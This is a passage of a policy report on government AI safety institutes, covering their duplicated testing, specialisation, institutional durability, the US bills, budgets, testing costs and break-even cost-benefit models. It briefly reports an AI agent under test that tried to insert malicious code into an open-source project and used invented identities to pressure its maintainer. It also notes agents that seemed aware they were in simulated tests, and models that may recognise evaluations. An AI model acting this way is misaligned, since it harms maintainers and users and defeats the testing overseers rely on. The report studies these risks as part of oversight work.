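The pilot is good evidence for repeating tests, since Singapore might not have found its error without two other results to compare with its own. But a second team is most likely to find mistakes if it works differently from the first. In the language test, Japan and Australia reran parts of the work with the same prompts and almost the same settings. They could discover whether Singapore's computers had affected the results, but not whether the prompts were badly chosen. As more institutes adopt the same software and guide, their results will be easier to compare but more likely to share faults.

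Institutes' access to models limits when they can do this checking. Any institute with enough computing power can repeat a test on an open-weight model. Before a closed model is released, a second institute rarely has time to repeat the work, even if the company allows it. AISI, for example, had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. Smaller institutes can therefore correct earlier findings after a model is released, but they will seldom affect the decision to release it.

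Repeating dangerous tests also multiplies the chances of an accident, while repeating a study of an AI judge is much safer. In the July 2026 incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest tests, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. Wählisch concludes that Germany's institute will need strict limits on its agents' internet access and constant monitoring. If ten institutes ran such tests, each would need those protections, which a small team might find hard to maintain.

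Repeating tests is most useful in an intermediate world, where researchers need to know which methods work before relying on them. Another institute could use different records or another language to repeat AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor, and developers would learn whether the model's blind spots are general.

If alignment is hard, agreement between institutes could mislead a government. A model that recognises one institute's test may recognise all of them, and ten reassuring results would then provide little more evidence of safety than one. In the English part of the 2025 agent test alone, Seah and colleagues noted at least seven cases in which agents seemed aware that their surroundings were simulated.

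### Specialisation

The network's members have begun to divide up questions of method. For their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, Singapore's institute published advice on testing complete AI products rather than the models inside them. Canada's wrote about which details testers should publish or withhold. The French institute advised testers with few resources to first ask what decision a result would inform, and to try a quick test before a long one. The advice is sensible, and writing it didn't require access to an unreleased model. But these essays are a small step towards specialisation, and AISI's staff could probably have written all three.

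Singapore has led or co-led every joint test, written guides for the human reviewers and built its own testing software. Other institutes can therefore rely on it for language testing instead of each developing the same skills.

Germany now has to decide how broad its institute's remit should be. The industry association Bitkom wants the institute to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological independence. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favour a broader remit that includes privacy, healthcare, employment and policing. Bitkom's version would be more directly relevant to alignment, but it would overlap more with the work of AISI and the US center, and Germany would probably have worse access than they do. The broader version would be more useful if alignment turns out to be easy.

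A smaller institute could also take on the research into verifying limits on AI development that Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to lead. Both Washington and Beijing might find Singapore a more acceptable host. Specialising in verification would be most valuable if alignment is hard, while research on AI judges and monitors would matter more if alignment is of intermediate difficulty.

### A reserve if a large institute fails

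The network has already had a partial test of this idea. The United States helped to lead the pilot in 2024, but in the language exercise a few months later its only recorded contribution was to the analysis of some accompanying hacking tests, and it took no part in the agent test. The other members completed their largest exercise so far without it, using a version of the hacking tasks that the US center had written and made public. By then, six of the eight bodies in the table of members had run models in at least one joint test, so Britain and the United States were not the only members able to do so.

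This reserve exists partly because the institutes duplicate one another's skills. If Singapore alone knew how to run large language tests, the network would waste less effort but lose that ability if Singapore closed its institute. Some overlap is therefore worth the extra effort. Keeping the skills current is difficult, and Adan and colleagues found no further published joint test by October 2026, fifteen months after the agent test.

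The smaller institutes are a much weaker reserve for testing unreleased models. Even AISI lost access for a time in autumn 2026. The White House had no obvious reason to be more generous to Canada or Japan, and a smaller institute can offer a company less free testing in return for access. If AISI closed, the others could keep using its methods, hire some of its staff and go on testing open-weight models, which trail the frontier by some months, but they could not quickly replace its early warnings. The EU AI Office could at least use the law to demand information, though mainly about models sold in Europe.

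If alignment is easy or moderately difficult, a reserve that works with models a few months old can preserve much of the value of public testing. If alignment is hard, that delay may be too long. But a halt to AI development would need the support of many governments, and a Japanese or Kenyan minister may not want to rely on a British letter or an American briefing. The minister's own experts could judge whether the evidence was convincing, if the country holding it would share it. The joint tests have given them little practice at this, because none examined whether a model would deceive its developers or resist their control.

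## Whether expertise survives a change of priorities

The smaller institutes would be most useful as a reserve if Britain or the United States closed its own institute. Neither had done so by December 2026, although both had changed leaders since creating their institutes. But an institute can stay open and still lose most of what made it useful, so its survival alone doesn't show that state expertise lasts.

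### The parts of an institute

An institute has a name, a legal basis (the law or ministerial decision that keeps it open), a staff, access to models, freedom to publish, and influence on decisions. It can lose any one of these and keep the others. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Part | AISI | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Changed once | Changed twice |
| Legal existence | Intact, but no law of its own | Intact, but no law of its own |
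| Staff | Larger than ever reported before; two leading figures left full-time posts in 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's size; no permanent director |
| Model access | Voluntary; lapsed and returned in autumn 2026 | Voluntary; no known interruption |
| Publication | Continues, including on American models | Stopped for American frontier models, continues for Chinese ones |
| Influence | Strong with the prime minister | Weak in the main decisions of 2026 |

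Both bodies still exist in law, but they have fared very differently in publication and influence. Transformer wrote that the American one "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined". The American body still reports on Chinese models, and NIST's news list includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

Some of these losses are much easier to reverse than others. A minister can restore an institute's name in a day. Officials can release a suppressed report whenever they like, though by then the model may have been on sale for months. AISI needed weeks to regain access to new models. Losing staff is the most serious loss, because a scattered team takes years to rebuild. The American halt on publication may therefore do some of its damage through staffing, since researchers who cannot publish have one less reason to accept a government salary.

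How much each loss matters also depends on how hard alignment is. Losing the right to publish matters most if alignment is of intermediate difficulty, and losing influence matters most if it is hard.

### How long government bodies last

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organisations that existed in a sample of US federal departments in 1923 and looked for them again in 1973. He found 148 (85%). The 27 deaths amount to roughly one organisation in 300 each year, which was lower than the failure rate of American businesses.

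Kaufman's method makes government bodies look more durable than they are. He counted an organisation as surviving if it remained a recognisable unit, even if its name or duties changed. He also compared only two points in time, so he missed agencies that opened and closed between them, such as one that ran from 1935 to 1946.

David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tracked the agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% of them no longer existed by 1997. Political turnover was a major cause, as an agency was more likely to be terminated when its opponents held power than when its founders did.

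In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), Lewis found that agencies insulated from the president lasted longer. He used survival analysis, which estimates how each feature of an agency changes its risk of closing in a given year. Congress can insulate an agency by placing it outside the main departments, giving it a board instead of a single head, or giving its leaders fixed terms. Statute matters partly because Congress uses it to add these protections. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and Lewis examined 425 agencies and found that those created by the executive alone were significantly less insulated than those created by legislation.

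Insulation may have less effect than these results suggest. Congress is more likely to insulate a body that already has powerful supporters, and such a body would probably last longer anyway.

The US center has none of Lewis's protections because it sits inside a department, under a single director whom the administration can dismiss. AISI has none either. But American figures are a poor guide to Britain, because a government with a Commons majority can change the law far more easily than a president can. The Public Bodies Act 2011 allowed ministers to abolish some statutory bodies by order, without a new Act for each.

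Both researchers measured only whether agencies continued to exist, so their results don't show whether the surviving agencies could still do their jobs. Kaufman's method would count the US center as a survivor simply because it still exists.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it. Its staff typically spent a year or more on a study and consulted a panel of outside experts and interested groups. The office published about 750 reports over its life. Near the end, it had fewer than 200 staff and cost about $22 million a year.

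The Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995, although it was very secure on paper, with its own statute, a bipartisan board and no presidential control. The Republicans who took over Congress that January had promised to cut the legislature's own spending, and they stopped the office's funding. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still exists legally, but it has no staff or money.

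Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), argues that the Office of Technology Assessment adopted neutrality as a strategy for surviving between two parties. Its reports set out options without recommending one. This earned it respect from both parties, but evidently too few members needed the office enough to fight for it.

The office's reports are still available online. They are useful to historians and to people designing similar bodies, but a report on the computing of 1994 is little help to a legislator now. The office's method came back into use in 2002, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, began a small trial of technology assessment. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team. That year a House committee also proposed $6 million to reopen the old office, whose original staff had long since gone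 elsewhere, but the final budget left the money out.

Congress thus took seven years to regain a little of this capacity and 24 to build a substantial team. The delay was tolerable for many subjects, but an AI institute that closed for seven years could resume almost nothing except its procedures.

### The Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, which ministers copied when they designed the 2023 AI taskforce, ended because it had largely done its job. The government created it in April 2020, and Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in new medicines, became its chair the next month. Industry specialists, many on temporary terms, worked alongside civil servants.

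The taskforce also had to spend money before anyone knew which approach would work. It bought several kinds of vaccine because it expected some to fail, and by the end of 2020 it had secured 357 million doses of seven candidates. Each purchase was a bet on one technology, so the spending was closer to the split budget in this report's illustrative calculation than to a difficulty-agnostic investment. The bets were good because the team could judge all of them.

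Bingham left at the end of 2020. In 2022 the government divided the remaining work between the UK Health Security Agency, which took over the supply of Covid vaccines, and the Office for Life Sciences, which deals with the industry.

The parts that an ordinary department could make routine survived best. The health agency kept buying vaccines, and a ten-year partnership with Moderna, signed in December 2022, brought a vaccine factory to Oxfordshire. The ability to assess an unproven technology and close a deal within weeks was harder to pass on, because the people who had it had returned to their companies. Bingham later complained that the government had let this expertise go.

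If alignment is easy, moving AISI's specialists into existing agencies might at first preserve about three-quarters of their value, but probably less after a few years. The National Cyber Security Centre would keep people who run tests it needs every week, but it would have little reason to replace a researcher who left after studying whether models deceive their developers.

### The bills to put the US center into law

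Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has led two attempts to give the US center a legal basis. At the start of June, he and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft of the broader bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). He introduced the narrower bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 18 June with co-sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

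| | AI Security and Innovation Act (text of 16 June) | Great American AI Act (draft of 2 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Authorised funding | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Experts hired outside normal pay rules | Up to 15 | No limit |
| Role towards developers | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing, plus licensing of the auditors that developers must hire |
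| Publication | Director may publish assessments | Regular summaries of audit findings |
| Director | Commerce secretary appoints; no fixed term | Commerce secretary appoints; no fixed term |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

The narrower bill would mostly write into law what the center already does. It would also rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the abbreviation CAISI, with the S standing for "Security" instead of "Standards". Transformer reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the center to carry on much as before, "maybe a little bit better".

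The broader draft would make the center something close to a regulator. Private auditors would check whether developers were following the law and taking adequate precautions against catastrophe. The center would license these auditors, read their reports, discipline those who broke the rules, and refer suspected violations by developers to the attorney general. Developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations, but they would have to report serious incidents, including loss of control of a model, within 15 days of discovering them.

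Money was the main difficulty in committee. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the limit on expert hires. He withdrew both, admitting that nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the center needed. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that capped new bills at that amount.

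#### After the November elections

Neither bill had become law by early December. In mid-November, the American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still listed the June committee vote as the last action. Any bill this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce theirs.

The broader draft was never introduced. Most Democrats thought it would override too many state AI laws, and its drafters have since tried to pass it in pieces. One piece is the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte describes it as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, so it revives part of the dispute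 over state laws. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems and pressed for a committee vote in September.

The elections improved the prospects for AI legislation in general. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, written the morning after, Hashim (2026) thought Democrats might win 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, and judged strong legislation much more likely. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that the party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver it.

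Trump can still veto any bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. By Hashim's early count, Democrats would need 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a new House caucus on AI safety had 26 founding members in November. Seven were Republicans, far fewer than the 29 needed for an override.

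The narrower bill is more likely to avoid a veto, because every Republican who voted on it in committee supported it and it gives the center no power over companies. It could still fail from neglect, since Democrats who can now hope for binding rules may see little reason to spend time on a bill without them.

### What a statute would protect

Transformer argues that putting the center into law would "help insulate it from political influence" and stop a hostile administration from dismantling it. It is largely right about dismantling. A commerce secretary could not abolish the center with a memo, and because the center's legal duties would include evaluating American frontier systems, an administration could not lawfully confine it to Chinese ones. But comparing the narrower bill with the events of 2026 shows that Transformer is too hopeful about political influence.

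The bill would not have kept Collin Burns in his job, since it would give the director neither a fixed term nor protection against dismissal. It would also have done little to prevent the halt to published reports. The director would decide whether to publish, but a director who can be dismissed at any time is unlikely to defy the White House over a report.

Publication could become harder. Under both texts, the center could not release information a company supplied without the company's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. These limits would encourage developers to cooperate, but they might also let developers object to a report on an unreleased model, depending on how courts separated the company's information from the center's own findings.

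The bill would give the director more influence than its modest reputation suggests. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These provisions would have given Chris Fall a claim to a seat when officials first discussed Mythos and Fable in June, but not a place in the private conversations among the president's advisers, where much of the argument seems to have happened.

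Neither text would guarantee the center's funding. An authorisation permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, but the center would receive only what Congress appropriated each year. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the law that created it. The broader draft partly addresses this risk by letting the center charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend the income without another vote. The fees would help protect it from cuts by Congress, but would make it somewhat dependent on the industry it oversees.

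Staff would gain a little, since the 15 experts could earn up to the vice-president's official salary. That is generous for a public servant but far below what leading AI companies pay. Access to models would remain voluntary.

The narrower bill also does little to protect work on alignment. It names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the threats to test for. A director could add loss of control under the bill's more general wording, but would not have to. The broader draft includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user among the catastrophic risks that developers must manage and auditors must assess.

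Both laws would also expire. If Congress passed them in early 2027, the broader one would lapse in early 2030 and the narrower one in early 2032. Each would outlast Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, so politicians who had not created it would decide whether to renew it. In Lewis's data, such changes of power put agencies at risk. The center might continue after the law lapsed, as it does now without one, but only for as long as the administration wanted it.

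### Whether a vague mission helps

A body with a loosely defined purpose can describe itself differently to each new government. The US center has described its work as safety, standards and now superintelligence, while many of the same people kept testing models. A body that existed only to prevent AI from escaping human control would have found it much harder to win the unanimous committee vote. Republicans could support the center because it also measures Chinese models and looks for security flaws.

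Bullock's view of how policy changes supports this approach. Bullock told Transformer to expect long lulls in lawmaking and sudden bursts when "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked". If so, keeping the experts in post until the burst comes matters more than what their institute is called in the meantime. The Vaccine Taskforce had a clear mission, fulfilled it and broke up. An institute devoted solely to loss of control could break up before fulfilling its mission, if models behaved well for a decade and ministers concluded that the danger had passed.

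The opposing view is that such a body survives by giving up the work that justified it. Suppose an institute has ten alignment researchers and, in a quiet year, its managers move eight of them to computer security because that is what ministers ask about. The institute keeps its name, budget and headcount, but when a minister later asks whether a new model has hidden aims, only two people can answer. Avoiding controversy doesn't guarantee survival either. The Office of Technology Assessment avoided making recommendations for two decades, and Congress still defunded it.

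Britain's change of priorities has worked out well so far. AISI dropped its work on bias, took on work on crime, and still publishes research on whether people can oversee advanced models. The result is worse in the United States, where the center kept its testers and its access to models but no longer speaks publicly about the models that matter most. Outsiders cannot tell whether it still looks for signs that American models are misaligned.

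Vague duties can therefore do far more harm than a vague name. Congress could keep the broad name and require the center to test the most capable American models every year for loss of control. The narrower bill would already require the commerce secretary to send two congressional committees an annual report on the center's goals, gaps in its staff and worrying new capabilities, and that report could include the test results. Congress would then have a chance to notice within a year if the center stopped testing.

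## What the institutes cost and what they would have to achieve

A legal duty to test the most capable models every year is worth little without the money to do it well. AISI and the US center are both small items in their governments' budgets, so either would pay for itself if it made a large enough disaster even slightly less likely. However, nobody has measured how much either institute reduces the risk.

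### Current budgets

Official plans from DSIT (2025) give AISI £66 million for the year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". The department calls these figures a guide. The spending tables in DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) do not list AISI separately, so they do not show what it actually spent. A minister said in July 2026 that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported, so its later spending may appear in different accounts.

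In October the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the money has to last the three years to March 2030 and is spread evenly, it would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year.

The US center received $10 million in regular funding for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings its total for the year to about $15 million. Its parent agency, NIST, has a budget of $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research, according to a letter to Congress from ARI (2026) and other groups.

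| Body | Yearly budget | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025–26 | £66 million | About $88 million |
| AISI, 2026–27, before the October increase | £60 million | About $80 million |
| US center, 2026, regular funding | $10 million | $10 million |
| US center, 2026, with half of the loan | $15 million | $15 million |
| US center, president's request for 2027 | $27 million | $27 million |

The dollar figures for AISI use the exchange rate in Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026), which equates £600 million with $800 million. They also explain why Transformer gives a funding gap of almost six to one and the AP story on ABC News gives one of about eight to one. AISI's $88 million for 2025–26 is 5.9 times the $15 million that includes the loan, and its $80 million for 2026–27 is 8 times $10 million. The two reports therefore probably also used different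 years for the British figure.

The smaller institutes seem to cost much less. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that one technical expert costs the US government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the 59 people credited in the 2025 joint test of AI agents would cost about $21 million a year to employ full-time. This is a rough guide, because pay differs between countries, many of the 59 had other work, and the institutes also employ people who weren't credited.

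AI companies have far more to spend. Anthropic's share of its five-year project with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, two and a half times AISI's planned budget for 2026–27. That money pays for only one kind of safety work at one company. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered Britain's new biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits to use their models, according to Reuters. That is more than three years of AISI's planned funding, although the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value.

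IFP estimated in spring 2026 that the US center would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million to do all of it. With $26 million, it could run basic tests but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. If the center received the same share of the government budget as its British counterpart, it would get $850 million.

### Why thorough tests are becoming expensive

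An AI agent uses tokens for every step it takes, and a tester has to decide how many to allow. If the agent reaches the limit, the test counts as a failure, even if the agent would have succeeded with more tokens. *More compute, more capability*, an AISI briefing from July 2026, reports that models solved around 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and that some tasks took 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a limit below 30 million.

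Low token limits in tests can badly mislead a government about what a model can do. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of hacking task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The limit also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

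The cost rises as models become able to do longer tasks. In AISI's data on hacking and software engineering, a task that takes a person ten times as long requires about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI roughly estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions.

Suppose a billion tokens cost $1,000, and an institute gives each new model 50 week-long tasks with ten attempts at each. If each attempt uses a billion tokens, testing one model costs $500,000, and testing 12 models a year costs $6 million. That would take 7.5% of AISI's $80 million but 40% of the US center's $15 million. It would also use up the whole computing budget of IFP's fully equipped center, which works out at just under $6 million.

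Several things could keep these costs down. The price of a token is falling, although models can do increasingly long tasks. More tokens also don't improve results on every test. On a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit, probably because agents benefit most from extra tokens when they can check their own work, for example by running a program. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but does not yet know whether that will work.

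An institute can also choose its limits more carefully. In earlier research, AISI calculated the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $150 each and three succeed, each success costs $500. This figure is lowest at an intermediate limit, because hardly any attempts succeed under a very low limit, and a very high one wastes money on runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

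Staff can cost much more than computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attacks on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, cost about $2,000 in total. If six people worked full-time for five months to build the network, their time cost about $875,000 at IFP's rate, and AISI already needs a harder one. IFP assumed that a set of tests could last for many years without major changes, which now looks much too optimistic for tests of the best models.

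Longer tasks can also need experts to judge the results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment that AISI researchers helped run to test whether agents could do open-ended AI research. The agents got six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then had to judge whether the agents' work was good enough to publish.

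### The break-even calculation

An institute pays for itself in a given year if

*L* × *r* × *h* > *C*.

*L* is the loss from a disaster, and *C* is what the institute costs that year. *r* is how much the yearly probability of the disaster falls if officials have good advice and follow it. *h* is the chance that the institute has such advice when officials need it and that they act on it.

If an institute costs $80 million a year and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the institute breaks even when *r* is $80 million ÷ $1 trillion, or 8 in 100,000. This assumes that officials always get and follow good advice. If they do so half the time, *r* must double to 16 in 100,000. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so a $1 trillion disaster would be large but not unprecedented.

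The losses and probabilities in this table are invented to show how the answer changes with the difficulty of alignment.

| World | Loss | Chance of good advice that officials follow | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: a severe attack using obedient AI | $100 billion | 80% | 100 in 100,000 |
| Intermediate: a failure that research could have prevented | $1 trillion | 50% | 16 in 100,000 |
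| Hard, and the state cannot make developers stop | $100 trillion | 2% | 4 in 100,000 |
| Hard, and the state can make developers stop | $100 trillion | 20% | 0.4 in 100,000 |

The institute has to achieve the most in the easy world, because the loss there is smaller. In the hard world the loss is so large that the institute could pay for itself even if officials almost never acted on its advice. But a finance minister should be suspicious of this result, because almost any project can pass if its supporters imagine a large enough loss. The size of the loss also makes no difference if *r* is zero, as it would be if the government could do nothing to prevent the disaster.

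The formula also helps explain why a cheap institute may not be good value. If officials follow the US center's advice 5% of the time, the advice must, when followed, reduce the probability of a $1 trillion loss by 30 in 100,000 to justify the center's $15 million annual budget. AISI costs more than five times as much, but would need a reduction of only 16 in 100,000 if ministers followed its advice half the time. Raising the center's budget to $80 million would raise its break-even point to 160 in 100,000 if officials still followed its advice only 5% of the time.

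The break-even point also depends on whose losses a government counts. If 3% of a $1 trillion global loss fell on Britain, a government that counted only British losses would value preventing it at $30 billion. AISI's break-even point would then rise from 8 to about 270 in 100,000, even with perfect advice that ministers always followed. The case for paying for an institute is therefore much stronger if a government also values benefits to other countries, or if those countries share the cost.

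### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the value that American agencies put on saving a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. During Covid, the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

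In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. AI might kill everyone once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The chance that it does, after spending *x*, is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀ × *e*^(−*αx*).

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of the risk that money could remove, and *α* sets how quickly spending removes it. People should keep spending until the extra safety from the last dollar, valued by the life they stand to lose, is worth only as much as the present enjoyment that dollar could have bought.

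In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% risk, half of which money could remove, and gives no weight to future generations. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%.

| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
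| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output would remove only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |
| Initial risk of 0.1% | 0% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in a third of them.

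Society should spend something only if the product of three numbers is above 1: the share of removable risk that spending a year's output would remove, the number of years, and the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of income. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were a tenth as large, the product would be 0.3 and the best spending would be zero.

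The result of this test depends on how hard alignment is. In an easy world, the risk of extinction may be too small to justify any spending. An intermediate world is most like Jones's baseline, because the risk is serious and spending can remove much of it. In a hard world, the risk is larger, but spending may remove very little of it. If the initial risk is 10% and spending could remove a tenth of it, the result is 6, so spending is still worthwhile. If spending could remove only a hundredth, the result falls to 0.6 and society should spend nothing.

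Jones's results do not show that a testing institute is a good use of money. On Jones's figure of about $85,000 of output per person, 1% of American output is roughly $280 billion a year, nearly 19,000 times the US center's budget. No institute could usefully spend that much. The model treats all spending on the risk alike and assumes how effective that spending is. It gives a government a reason to look for effective projects but does not identify any.

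### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, applies the methods that American agencies use for road safety and pollution to nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, Shulman and Thornley put the combined risk at about 1.85% over the next decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Much of the combined risk comes from Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, which they call one of the more speculative estimates.

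Their proposed programme costs less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money goes on preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance research might cost up to $10 billion, and the programme does not include a testing institute as a separate item. Shulman and Thornley think the whole programme would reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value that reduction in four steps:

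- Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, the reduction saves an expected 181,500 American lives.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Officials count future benefits for less than present ones. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and they discount it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
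- That exceeds the $400 billion cost, so the programme passes.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the programme would pass a cost-benefit test even if benefits to future generations were ignored. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. With a more typical value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

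The conservative version is less secure than it looks from these ratios. Health officials often value a treatment by the years of healthy life it adds. At $100,000 for each of those years, the benefit drops to $412 billion, barely above the cost, and at $50,000 the programme as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that many of its individual parts would still pass.

The AI part depends most on judgement. Pandemics as bad as Covid have historically happened about once a century. If a programme reduced the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points, it would be worth $16 trillion × 0.002, or $32 billion a year. There is no such historical rate for AI disasters. To defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at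 least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the exercise doesn't measure how many disasters the programme would prevent.

AISI's break-even point of 8 in 100,000 a year adds up to about 0.08 percentage points over ten years. That is nearly as large as the reduction they conservatively expect from $400 billion of spending, whereas AISI would cost $800 million. The comparison is imperfect because a $1 trillion disaster is much smaller than one that kills 5 billion people, and may be easier to prevent. But 8 in 100,000 is a more demanding target than it first appears.

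### Why a low break-even point does not prove success

Nobody could observe a reduction this small. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is 1% without an institute and 0.992% with one. Telling those two rates apart by counting disasters would take millions of years of records. Supporters can therefore always estimate the reduction at 8 in 100,000, and critics at 1 in 100,000, with equal plausibility. An institute could even make a disaster more likely by giving false reassurance.

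Many other projects would pass the same test. Each of METR's main lines of work costs around $5 million for 2026, so it would break even by reducing the probability of a $1 trillion loss by 0.5 in 100,000, if officials and companies always used its findings. A government with $80 million therefore has to ask whether AISI reduces the risk by more than 16 such projects would. In practice, it could not find 16 equally good teams because experts are scarce.

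Money for AI safety also competes with ordinary research. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending brings £8 of net benefits in the long run. To do as well, AISI would have to produce benefits worth nine times its cost, which raises its target from 8 to 72 in 100,000. A fairer comparison would be with the next project the government would fund, which may do worse than average.

The value of extra money may also change as an institute grows. The first ten researchers probably choose the most important tests, so the next ten may add less. But returns can rise sharply at certain points. If a model needs 30 million tokens to complete an attack, evaluators who limit the test to 20 million may wrongly conclude that it cannot, and paying for the last 10 million could reverse that conclusion. A few extra staff may also help a lot if a team is too small to finish testing before a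 model's release. IFP thinks the US center could hire many more people to study hidden malicious behaviour and resistance to attacks before the benefits began to shrink.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a hearing in July that more money would help the center recruit experts to work in government temporarily, FedScoop reported. Such recruits would improve the center's advice, but in a case like the export decision on Mythos and Fable, a larger budget would help only if it also gave the center more influence.

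### Data that would help

Governments could start by publishing what their institutes spend on staff, computing, grants and each major test. Every test result should come with the token limit and a chart of how performance changed as the limit rose, so that readers can see whether the model was still improving at the highest limit tested.

To estimate *r*, an institute could record each serious fault it finds, whether the company already knew about it, and how long the company took to fix it. If AISI, METR and the company's own testers examined the same model without sharing results, researchers could see which faults only AISI caught. The access dispute of autumn 2026 prevented AISI from testing Mythos 5.1 before release. Researchers could compare the faults that emerged in that model after release with those that emerged in similar models AISI did test. A single model would prove little,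 but the comparison would become more useful if such interruptions recurred.

To estimate *h*, officials could keep a confidential log of every important warning, who received it, when, and what they did next. The log would have to include the warnings they ignored, because a list of successes alone would make any institute look influential. Before reading an institute's report, officials could also write down what they intended to do, which would help to separate the decisions it changed from those it only supported. An independent auditor with a security clearance could then publish the totals without revealing the confidential details.
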